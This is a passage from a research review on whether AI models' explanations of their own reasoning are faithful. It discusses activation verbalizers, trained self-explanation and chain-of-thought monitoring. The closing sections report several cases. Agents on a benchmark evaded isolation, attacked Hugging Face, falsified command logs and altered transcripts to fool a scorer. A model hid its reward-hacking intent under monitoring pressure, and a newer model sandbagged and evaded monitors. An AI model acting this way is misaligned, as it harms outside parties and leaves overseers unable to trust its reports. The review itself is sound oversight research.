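Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The researchers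 therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to specific claims that recur.

Longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly. Doing this only briefly at the end of training made the explanations more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false.

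All of these checks cover claims about the input text. A claim that a model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against that text, so the advice to trust themes may not apply to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly, by changing how likely Claude was to suspect a test. When they made test prompts more realistic, signs of suspicion in the explanations became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven tests. Steering Claude's activations towards awareness of testing made these signs more frequent, and steering away from it made them less frequent. This is fairly good evidence that such explanations track something real, but it doesn't show whether any particular explanation is true.

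### Whose knowledge does the verbalizer report?

A true explanation may still reveal nothing about the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information *privileged* if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper tests two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which led to activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

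They started with tests that earlier studies had used, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given only the input text and the question, so the tests couldn't show that either method had learned anything from the activations. They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the question types, so recovering the input text could explain much of LIT's success.

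In the last set of experiments, they taught the studied model facts about fictional people and asked the verbalizer about them:

| What the studied model had learned | LIT's accuracy on a person's country |
|---|---|
| countries that fit the names | 72% |
| countries shuffled among the names | 3% |
| invented countries | 0% |

The verbalizer seems to have guessed from the names. When the facts were shuffled, its answers matched the original facts better than they matched the ones the studied model had learned. The researchers then reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer knew the invented facts and the studied model didn't. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but none of the knowledge behind them came from the studied model.

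The 0% result is weaker evidence against verbalizers than the reversed experiment. The activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form, and a verbalizer can hardly be expected to name an invented country it has never seen.

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this critique with their own test. They taught models shuffled facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only the sentence "My name is" and a name. The oracles had never learned these facts. On the open models, fully trained oracles got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. A given answer was often true of only three to five people, so guessing would rarely have worked, and the oracles must have got some information from the activations. The models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people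 correctly, so the oracles still missed most of the information.

Li and colleagues' main experiments didn't cover activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, but their objection applies to the audit of the misaligned model. The autoencoder started as a copy of that model, so its weights also contained information about the invented Oxford study. When an explanation mentioned reward-model biases, that information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer. Either source is useful to an investigator who only wants to know what the misaligned model has learned, but the explanation is weak evidence that the model's activations represented reward models when it added the chocolate. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a version of Haiku that wasn't trained on the documents would help separate the two sources, because any mention of the study there would have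 to come from the verbalizer.

Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of a model's activations can bring out information that the model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B about the people who wrote various texts, such as what their native language was. For nearly every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from the explanations of its activations than from the texts. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the texts alone. A good enough reader could therefore get the information from the texts, so it wasn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense.

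### What a verbalizer could add for a learned game

None of these studies used a verbalizer on an agent that was learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. Besides the rigged tool, the closest case is a set of 62 clerical tasks. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to look up facts that weren't available, then kept the runs in which it invented an answer without disclosing it. Some explanations of the activations at the invented answer contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest the model represented the answer as made up. Explanations of honest runs were flagged only about 1% of the time, but the results varied a lot between training runs.

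A verbalizer could suggest variables that researchers studying a game-playing agent hadn't thought to look for. A probe for "holds the key" can't show that the agent is tracking a yellow tile, whereas a verbalizer's description might include the tile. But the tile is also on the screen, so the verbalizer might include it only because it recovered the input from the agent's internal states. It might also write "key" because it has learned that keys open doors, which would repeat the agent's own mistaken explanation.

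A correct description of an activation may still not be faithful to the agent's computation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explicitly judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, not whether it describes what the model goes on to compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that their explanations describe what an activation encodes at one point and can't show the algorithm a model uses. A verbalizer might show that the agent registers having stepped on the tile without showing that this is why it goes to the door.

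Auditors need to know what would change an agent's behaviour, and verbalizers have so far been poor at showing this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tried to tell from explanations of its activations whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the autoencoder didn't help, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, which found that explanations of activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

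Compute is another obstacle. The autoencoder for Claude generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A full game can easily be longer than that, so researchers would have to choose a few moments to examine.

In the key game, a good moment to translate the agent's internal state would be just before it turns towards the door, in levels where the key and the tile are far apart. If the explanations kept mentioning the tile and never the key, researchers would have a reason to train a probe for the tile. They could also change "tile" to "key" in an explanation, steer the agent with the difference, and see whether it looks for the key.

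## Can agents be built or trained to state their theories faithfully?

Researchers can design an agent so that it must act on the theory it writes down. They can also train an agent to describe its own computation, and check the descriptions by experiment.

### When the theory is the program

Suppose an agent for the key game writes its theory as a program. A function T in the program predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action, and a function G decides whether a state counts as a win. Before each move, a planner takes the current state s and searches for actions a₁ to aₙ such that

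G(T(… T(T(s, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ)) = "win"

The agent then makes the move a₁. This program is faithful by construction if four conditions hold:

1. Every move comes from the planner, and the agent has no other way to act.
2. The planner takes all its predictions from T and its only aim from G.
3. The program includes the code that works out the state s from the screen.
4. The auditor reads the version of the program that the planner ran for the move in question.

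To find out what such an agent would do if the key and the tile were in opposite corners, an auditor can run the planner on that level instead of using probes. This works even if the program is wrong about the game.

The auditor still has to read the program correctly. Suppose the program contains a variable called "has_key" that becomes true when the player steps on a yellow tile. The program is faithful because the planner computes with that variable, but an auditor who relies on the name will expect the agent to fetch a key.

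WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, comes close to meeting the conditions. Like Twin, it has a language model write a simulation in Python and revise it to fit the agent's observations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), WorldCoder chooses actions by running only the code, without calling the language model. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), a language model also writes Python simulators and repairs them after feedback. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) says such designs are appealing because they cleanly separate the language model, which writes the code, from the code, which acts as the world model.

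Even in such a system, the program explains only how the planner got from the theory to the move, not why the language model wrote that theory. A model that rewrites its program during play could decide on a move first and then adjust the program until the planner returns it. To check, researchers could change a rule in the program and see whether the model accepts the new plan. If it keeps rewriting the program until the planner returns the old plan, the language model is choosing the move.

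### Agents that can act without their program

Many newer agents let the language model decide when to use a simulator, which breaks the first condition. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that take images as input simulate an action before taking it. In the four interactive tasks, which included Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Yet most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on average with access to it. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models called a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and models misused its predictions in about 15%. Some overrode the simulation with their own confident reasoning.

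The study shows that an agent can have a correct, runnable model of its world and still choose its moves without using it. However, these models had not written the simulator, and they might rely more on a theory of their own.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an agent that writes its own program: OpenAI's Codex, which can edit files and run code. At the start of each game, Codex receives empty templates for a function that predicts the next state, code that converts between states and pictures, and a planner. It must fill these in as it plays. After each change, it is instructed to run a verifier, which replays the recorded moves inside the program and compares the predicted pictures with the real ones. It also has a *plan executor*, which carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game doesn't match the program's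 prediction.

With GPT-5.5, this agent finished 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in May 2026, with an average benchmark score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it finished eight and averaged 41.29%. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes failed because it settled too early on a wrong model and kept refining it instead of considering alternatives.

The agent had instructions to use the plan executor, but it could still send moves straight to the game. A saved program alone therefore doesn't show that a particular move came from the planner.

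Earlier versions of the set-up broke the second condition too. They let the agent start another copy of the game and try moves there without affecting its score. In one run with GPT-5.4, the agent appears to have started such a copy. In another, with GPT-5.5, it appears to have downloaded outside material about the game. If an agent chose moves with such help, its predictions came from the game or the internet, and its program would be an inaccurate account of how it chose those moves. Rodionov closed these loopholes and left the affected runs out of the results.

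### What a perfect replay proves

In the version Rodionov used for a second study, the verifier replays every recorded attempt from the first level onwards and requires all 64 × 64 cells of each predicted picture to match the recorded one. It skips the frames of animations. If the agent can't explain some visual detail, it may patch the picture by hand, but the verifier then prints a warning, and the agent is instructed to treat the patch as a sign that its theory is missing something.

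This tests the program's accuracy on past observations, not its faithfulness, because it compares the program with the game and doesn't examine how the agent chose its moves. The replay takes the recorded moves as inputs, so a program could pass even if a different player had made them. In the key game, a program with the key rule and one with the tile rule would both reproduce every training level perfectly, whichever agent wrote them.

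A second verifier checks the planner, but only on levels the agent has already completed. It runs the planner to get a list of moves and confirms that they win the level inside the program. The agent's instructions are to write the planner as early as possible, but an agent could win a level by its own reasoning and write the planner afterwards. That planner would pass the check even though it would be a reported theory written in code.

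The agent also keeps a description of its theory in words. Some prompts instruct it to keep this description consistent with the code, but neither verifier checks whether the two agree.

A designer could enforce the conditions instead of asking the agent to meet them. The program around the agent could send every move through the plan executor, run the verifier automatically and save the version of the theory behind each move. Exploration makes this difficult because, at the start of a game, the theory doesn't yet cover how to win, so the planner has no goal to search for. The language model then has to pick something to try, such as walking to an unexplored corner. The theory can explain how the agent gets there but not why the model chose that corner. The agent could label such moves as experiments, so that an auditor knows which moves the theory doesn't account for.

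### Four ways to keep a theory

The first agent combined a program, repeated simplification and replay, so it was impossible to tell from its scores which of these helped. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared four variants, each adding to the requirements of the one before. The first variant has to keep a theory in words only. The second must also maintain a program and planning code. The third is regularly prompted to simplify and generalise its program, and the fourth adds a fixed program layout and the verifiers. Each variant played the same 25 public games once with each model and effort setting.

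| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verified variant ranked first in all four settings, but twice by less than two points. With one run per game, differences that small could be luck. In its best setting, it scored only 4.8 on a game where it scored between 47.6 and 100 in the other settings. Requiring a program without the verifiers didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the variant that kept its theory in words did better. Model and effort made a larger and steadier difference. The average over the four variants rose from 34.4 in the weakest setting to 72.5 in the strongest.

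Rodionov then ran the first and last variants, with a few updates, on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verified variant finished all 183 levels and scored 98.97, while the words-only variant left five levels unfinished and scored 92.34. At maximum effort both finished every level. The words-only variant scored 95.97 and used 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verified variant scored 98.77 with 7,758 actions, but used more than three times as much computation by Rodionov's measure.

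These scores are weak evidence about performance on new games, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games had appeared and the model may have seen them in training. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access, but the model could still have recognised a game from its appearance.

### Where does the skill lie?

Rodionov measured only how well the agents played, so any answer to this question about their computation is an inference. If GPT-5.6 Sol can finish every level without maintaining a program, most of the skill needed for these games probably lies in the language model rather than the program. OpenAI's own test of the model also suggests this. Using the harness that kept its private reasoning and didn't require a written theory, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

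Like the other three variants, the words-only agent could still use Python, and it may have written short scripts to search for a route and then thrown them away. If so, part of its working theory was in those scripts, and the description it saved would leave that part out.

The verified agent's program, by contrast, may be an excellent model of the game that the agent hardly used. The agent probably benefited from it, since it finished more levels at lower effort. But the benefit could have come from writing the program, which forces the agent to look closely at every frame, rather than from planning with it.

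Rodionov has published the files from every run, so others could count how many moves the planner had produced before the agent made them. A better test would be to secretly change one rule in the program partway through a level, turn off the verifiers and see whether the agent's next moves change as the edited program implies. Without such a test, a program that a capable agent maintains but doesn't have to run is best treated as a consulted theory.

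### Training a model to predict experiments on itself

Most language models don't plan with a separate program, so researchers have also tried to train them to explain themselves. This requires examples of correct explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got these examples from interpretability experiments. For three kinds of question, they ran experiments on a target model, recorded the results, and trained an explainer, often a copy of the target, to state the results in words.

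The first asks what a direction v in the target's activations responds to. The right answer might be "city names" if v is active on "Tokyo" and "Paris". The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and the training answers were existing descriptions of its features. To score a description E, a separate model predicts from E alone how active the direction should be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activity:

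score(E) = average over texts of corr(h(t) · v, predicted activity at t given E)

Here h(t) is the target's activation vector at token t, and the correlation is computed over the tokens of each text. The researchers ask the explainer about a direction v by inserting v into its input as though it were a word.

The second kind of question concerns activation patching. The researchers give the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and copy in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to state whether the target's answer changes, and to what. For the third kind, the researchers add a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ask the explainer what the target would answer without it.

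| What the explainer had to state | Trained copy of the target | Trained model from another family | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| what a direction responds to | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| the result of a patch | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Scores are out of 100. In the first row, the target is Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model judged how closely each description matched the existing one. In the other rows, the target is Qwen3-8B, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

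The training made a large difference. Before it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half. With only 0.8% of the training examples, the Llama copy reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because a copy of the target model explains it better than other models do, even larger ones. On the first task, however, two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for chat, did just as well as the copy. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it learned from scratch how to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format, and 74.1 when the researchers trained the converter first. Much of the advantage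 therefore seems to come from having activations in the same format, as the researchers suggest.

The hint task doesn't have this problem, because the explainer receives only text. The copy's lead was also largest there, at 25 points. But a copy of Qwen could work out how Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. That would predict the target's behaviour well without necessarily describing how the target had processed the hint.

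The researchers also held the target fixed and trained only the explainer, a copy of the target. If the trained copy were then used to choose the agent's moves, its explanations would describe an earlier version of itself, and the researchers would have to run the experiments again.

None of the three tasks involved a learned rule, but the method could extend to one. Researchers could train agents on many small games, swap their activations, and teach a copy of each agent to answer questions such as "If your record of holding the key changed to yes, would you go to the door?" Many of the agents used in training would need to rely on the wrong cue. Otherwise an explainer would score well by always naming the sensible cue, and it would then be wrong about the tile agent.

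### Do trained explanations carry over?

Training a model to explain itself faithfully is more useful if it also improves kinds of explanation the model wasn't trained to give. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) studied this with two versions of Tulu-2, an older language model. The models classified short texts, for example as positive or negative, and then explained each decision in one of three styles: naming the word that mattered most, blacking out that word, or editing the text to reverse the decision.

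To construct training examples, the researchers measured how much each word w influenced a decision y about a text x:

influence(w) = p(y given x) − p(y given x with w blacked out)

Researchers trained models to base their explanations on the word that most influenced their decision. To test an explanation, they changed the text in the way the explanation implied would change the decision, and counted the explanation as faithful if the decision changed.

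Faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on positive and negative texts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the model named a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it edited the text. The 25.5% is better than it looks, because even the constructed explanations for that style passed the test only about 30% of the time. Removing the most influential word often isn't enough to change a decision, so an explanation can correctly name that word and still fail.

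Training transferred more consistently between styles of explanation than to new tasks. Models that had learned to name the word behind a decision also got better at editing the text to reverse it. A model trained to name one word also got better at naming several words and at explaining new kinds of classification, although the gains on new tasks were only a few percentage points. Training in the other two styles mostly didn't transfer to new tasks.

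The words changed sensibly with the task, from "hate" and "can't" in personal messages to "Iraq" and "Google" in news stories, which Doi and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned more than a fixed trick. But any good reader would guess that "hate" makes a message negative, so the models may have become better at guessing which words usually matter without learning anything about their own decisions. Researchers could check this by training a model on the words that influenced a different model. If that worked equally well, the gains would have little to do with self-knowledge.

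The training also changed the decisions the models had to explain. The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy, but in one case the larger model's accuracy on news stories fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. If a classifier has become less sure of its answers, they may also be easier to flip, which could raise its faithfulness score.

Li and colleagues also mention training a model's behaviour to match its explanation. In the key game, a designer could train the tile agent on levels where the key and the tile are apart until it did what its stated rule implies. The agent's claim about the door might then become faithful because the agent had changed. Someone would first have to notice that the rule and the behaviour differ, and the agent could still learn a different shortcut that fits the new levels.

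### Can an untrained copy play from the rule?

Another idea for training came from discussion of the February experiment, in which models learned Hot Square Capture but couldn't explain it. The trained model writes down the rules, and an untrained copy tries to play from them. The trained model gets more reward when the copy plays better, so nobody has to know the right explanation in advance.

If the trained model can see the position the copy has to play, it can write "move to b2" and earn the reward. The rules must therefore be the same for every position. The copy may pick up something from the text that a human reader would miss, since the two models began with the same weights. Using a different model as the reader would reduce this risk. If the trained model can't put anything useful into words at the start, no attempt earns more reward than another, so it has nothing to learn from.

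A more basic problem is that a rule can be good enough to play from without being the rule the model uses. The Claude model that described schoolbook addition but used another method would do well on this test. The tile agent shows how wrong the reward can be. Suppose the agent writes a rule, and an untrained copy follows it exactly in 50 ordinary levels and 50 with the key and the tile far apart. The copy loses a level if it goes to the door without the key.

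| The rule given to the copy | Levels the copy wins | Levels in which it makes the tile agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens when I hold the key | 100 | 50 |
| The door opens when I have stepped on a yellow tile | 50 | 100 |

A reward for winning favours the key rule, which the tile agent doesn't follow, while a reward for reproducing the agent's own moves, including its mistakes, favours the tile rule. Using the second reward is a simulatability test with the copy as the observer, so it has the same limits.

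Researchers can also search for the written instructions that best help a model perform a task it hasn't been trained on. This can produce readable rules for doing the task, but they needn't match what any trained model computes.

### When reward makes explanations look better

Rewarding an agent for explanations that a person or another model judges to be good can make the explanations more plausible without changing the behaviour they describe, like training a reporter that learns to say what people would believe. Suppose the tile agent gets 1 point for winning a level and another half point if a judge finds its stated rule sensible. In the ordinary levels, it wins whatever it writes. "The door opens when I hold the key" earns 1.5 points, while the faithful statement about the tile earns 1. Training will push the agent towards the statement about the key, but nothing in the reward pushes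 it to start tracking the key.

Training has made models' written reasoning less faithful. In 2025, Baker and others trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's chain of thought. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, strong enough training led the model to leave out the intention but keep cheating. Later work suggests that reasoning can become less revealing even if the reward depends only on the final output, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output.

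Rewarding a model only for good play gives it no direct incentive to please a reader, but the February experiment showed that it doesn't necessarily teach the model to explain itself either. Li et al. and Doi et al. instead trained their models towards explanations that experiments had supported, so an explanation could not earn reward just by sounding sensible.

A model trained to predict experimental results can also learn to do so without learning to report its own computation. One trained on the results of removing words, for instance, may learn only which words tend to matter in that kind of text. Researchers can guard against this by keeping one type of test out of training. For an agent in the key game, they could train explanations on activation swaps and never reward it for what it says about levels with the key and the tile apart. If its explanations predicted the results of the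 swaps but failed on those levels, the agent would have learned to predict the experiments but not to state the rule it follows.

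## What can a human auditor conclude from a stated theory?

Even a faithful explanation can mislead an auditor who misreads it. Most auditors have only the text, so their conclusions depend on how well they can tell what a model does with the sentences it writes.

### Can readers tell which sentences matter?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to read chains of thought and work out which earlier sentence a later one depended on. To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. By their definition, sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if

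M(q, sentences 1 to t − 1) ≉ M(q, sentences 1 to t − 1 without c)

where M is the next sentence the model writes after the question q and the sentences shown, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always picked its most likely next token, so random variation couldn't cause a difference.

The chains of thought were solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B to 15 easy school maths problems. Each of the 50 test questions marked four sentences, only one of which affected a particular later sentence, and showed how the later sentence would begin if that one were removed. Readers picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody got half the questions right. Readers who took longer or had a scientific background did no better. On 25 questions, at least half the readers agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

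In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model began to write about what it should find first. Most people would probably guess that "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint.

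Deleting the length probably made no difference because the model could still read it in the problem. If the same information is available elsewhere, then, the test misses a sentence that the model normally uses. Deleting a phrase like "let me break this down" may change the next sentence without changing the final answer, so a reader could do badly on this test and still understand how the model solved the problem. The results varied by model, from 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 down to a worse-than-guessing 20.9% for Qwen3.

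The study is still a good reason not to judge which line in an agent's notes affects its next step just by reading them. In the key game, that line might be "I'll check the corners first" rather than the one an auditor would expect, "The door opens when I hold the key."

### When readers stop checking

People can also overlook plain mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and asked participants how much they trusted the model. Trust depended most on whether participants agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed were also less likely to examine the reasoning. Participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as participants did when the reasoning had no errors. The link between agreement and checking is only an association, and people who check less may also be more likely to agree.

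An auditor already believes that keys open doors, so the tile agent's statement about the key is just the kind that might go unchecked.

Reading a model's reasoning can also make people neglect their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied this in hiring decisions. Participants worked with an AI system that showed no reasoning, a short version or a long one. Those who saw none waited as long as the short version took to appear, so that waiting time wouldn't explain the difference between those two groups. An auditor of the key game may know that the designer put a yellow tile beside every key, but may not think of it while absorbed in an agent's explanation that doesn't mention it.

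Participants who used *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns chains of thought into interactive diagrams, found the plain text demanding to check and said the diagrams helped them see how the steps connected. One said that trust "comes from understanding how it got this result". But the diagrams show how a reader would connect the sentences, and the model may not use them that way.

### Is unfaithful reasoning still informative?

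*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems, presented them as a way to interpret models. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies the cyclist as a road sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

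"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" requires an explanation to be logically sound, to affect the answer, and to include all the relevant causes. This is stricter than "faithful" as this report has used it so far, because a model that correctly reported its own bad inference would fail. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Some computation outside the text must have supplied the 13. The paper suggests that such gaps may be partly unavoidable, because a network computes many things in parallel and a step-by-step text can follow only one path at a time.

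*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from cases where models don't mention a planted hint. It argues that treating every such omission as unfaithful assumes a step-by-step account could capture the whole computation. The two papers seem to agree that no such account can, but they disagree about whether an incomplete one should still count as an explanation.

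METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which models could use clues to answer questions that they otherwise couldn't. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

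This makes sense because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose the door in the key game also needs a six-digit code. The code appears once, at the start, and the harness then deletes that frame and keeps only the agent's notes. An agent that later enters the code must have stored it in its notes in some form, even if the notes leave out other things.

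For the original key game, the two positions predict much the same thing. The agent has to track only one condition, which a network can easily do without writing, so METR's finding gives no reason to trust the sentence about the key. The positions differ more on a late ARC-AGI-3 level that takes a long plan. METR's finding suggests that a monitor could read the full reasoning and learn what the agent is relying on. Barez and colleagues would expect even that reasoning to leave out shortcuts and silent corrections. An auditor could have the agent play the level without writing anything. If it plays equally well, it doesn't need the text, but if it fails, it probably needs some of the text, though not every sentence.

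Detecting that a model used a clue is also easier than finding out which rule it follows. METR's finding is about the reasoning itself, but an outsider may see only the notes a model saves, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A medical model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases and justify it with textbook knowledge that a doctor can check. Similarly, the tile agent's statement would help a person learn the game but not predict where the agent will go.

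### An audit of agents that attacked a company

In 2026, METR had to work out why a large group of agents behaved as they did. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test run by OpenAI in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but in July about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

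For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate flags without breaking into anything. But they had a theory that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. The agents put enormous effort into altering their transcripts and finding out how the scorer worked. They also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, so that it wouldn't appear in their records. This behaviour is hard to explain unless the agents were acting on their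 false theory, so the theory they stated was probably faithful.

METR also tried to establish why agents had joined the attack. It had AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
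| shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling agents judged that getting information about the scorer was the main reason in about 60 of the 100 cases. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This fits the fact that many of the agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution.

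METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. It reports that its AI analysts were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It also couldn't rule out deception by the analysts, which used the same model as about 5% of the attackers. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested automatic labels on records of arithmetic and chemistry tasks and found that a label can be correct under its own rules and still misdescribe what happened. The 97 may include agents that mentioned the scorer but had joined for another reason.

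Normally, an auditor can compare an agent's words with a log of its actions. But in about 7% of these transcripts, agents had made the log show false results for some commands. METR found only small, obvious tests of this falsification, though it might have missed subtler ones. In one case, the agent's chain of thought revealed that it had altered the log by noting that the change had worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, possibly because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

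The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them, so an auditor who took such a statement as a sign that the agent would hold back would usually have been wrong. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent objected, and the first dropped the plan and cited the objection in its reasoning. This is better evidence that an agent's written reasoning guided its action, because the plan changed after the objection, although METR couldn't see what the agent would have done without it.

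Researchers could test the proposed motive by giving new agents the scorer's source code at the start and seeing whether fewer of them joined an attack. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a software package for such experiments, in which researchers change one part of an agent's harness and measure how its behaviour changes. But METR couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR therefore has much stronger evidence for what the agents wrote and did than for why they did it.

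### Newer models may reveal less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In OpenAI's tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage.

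These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would agree with METR's earlier finding about clues. However, according to OpenAI's more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell "across most output token lengths". So the decline isn't confined to short outputs, although a long output doesn't always mean a hard task.

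With such a model, an auditor can conclude less from what the text leaves out. If Sol's reasoning never mentioned a yellow tile, that would be weak evidence that the tile played no part. The same omission from Astra's reasoning would be even weaker evidence. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Auditing one sentence

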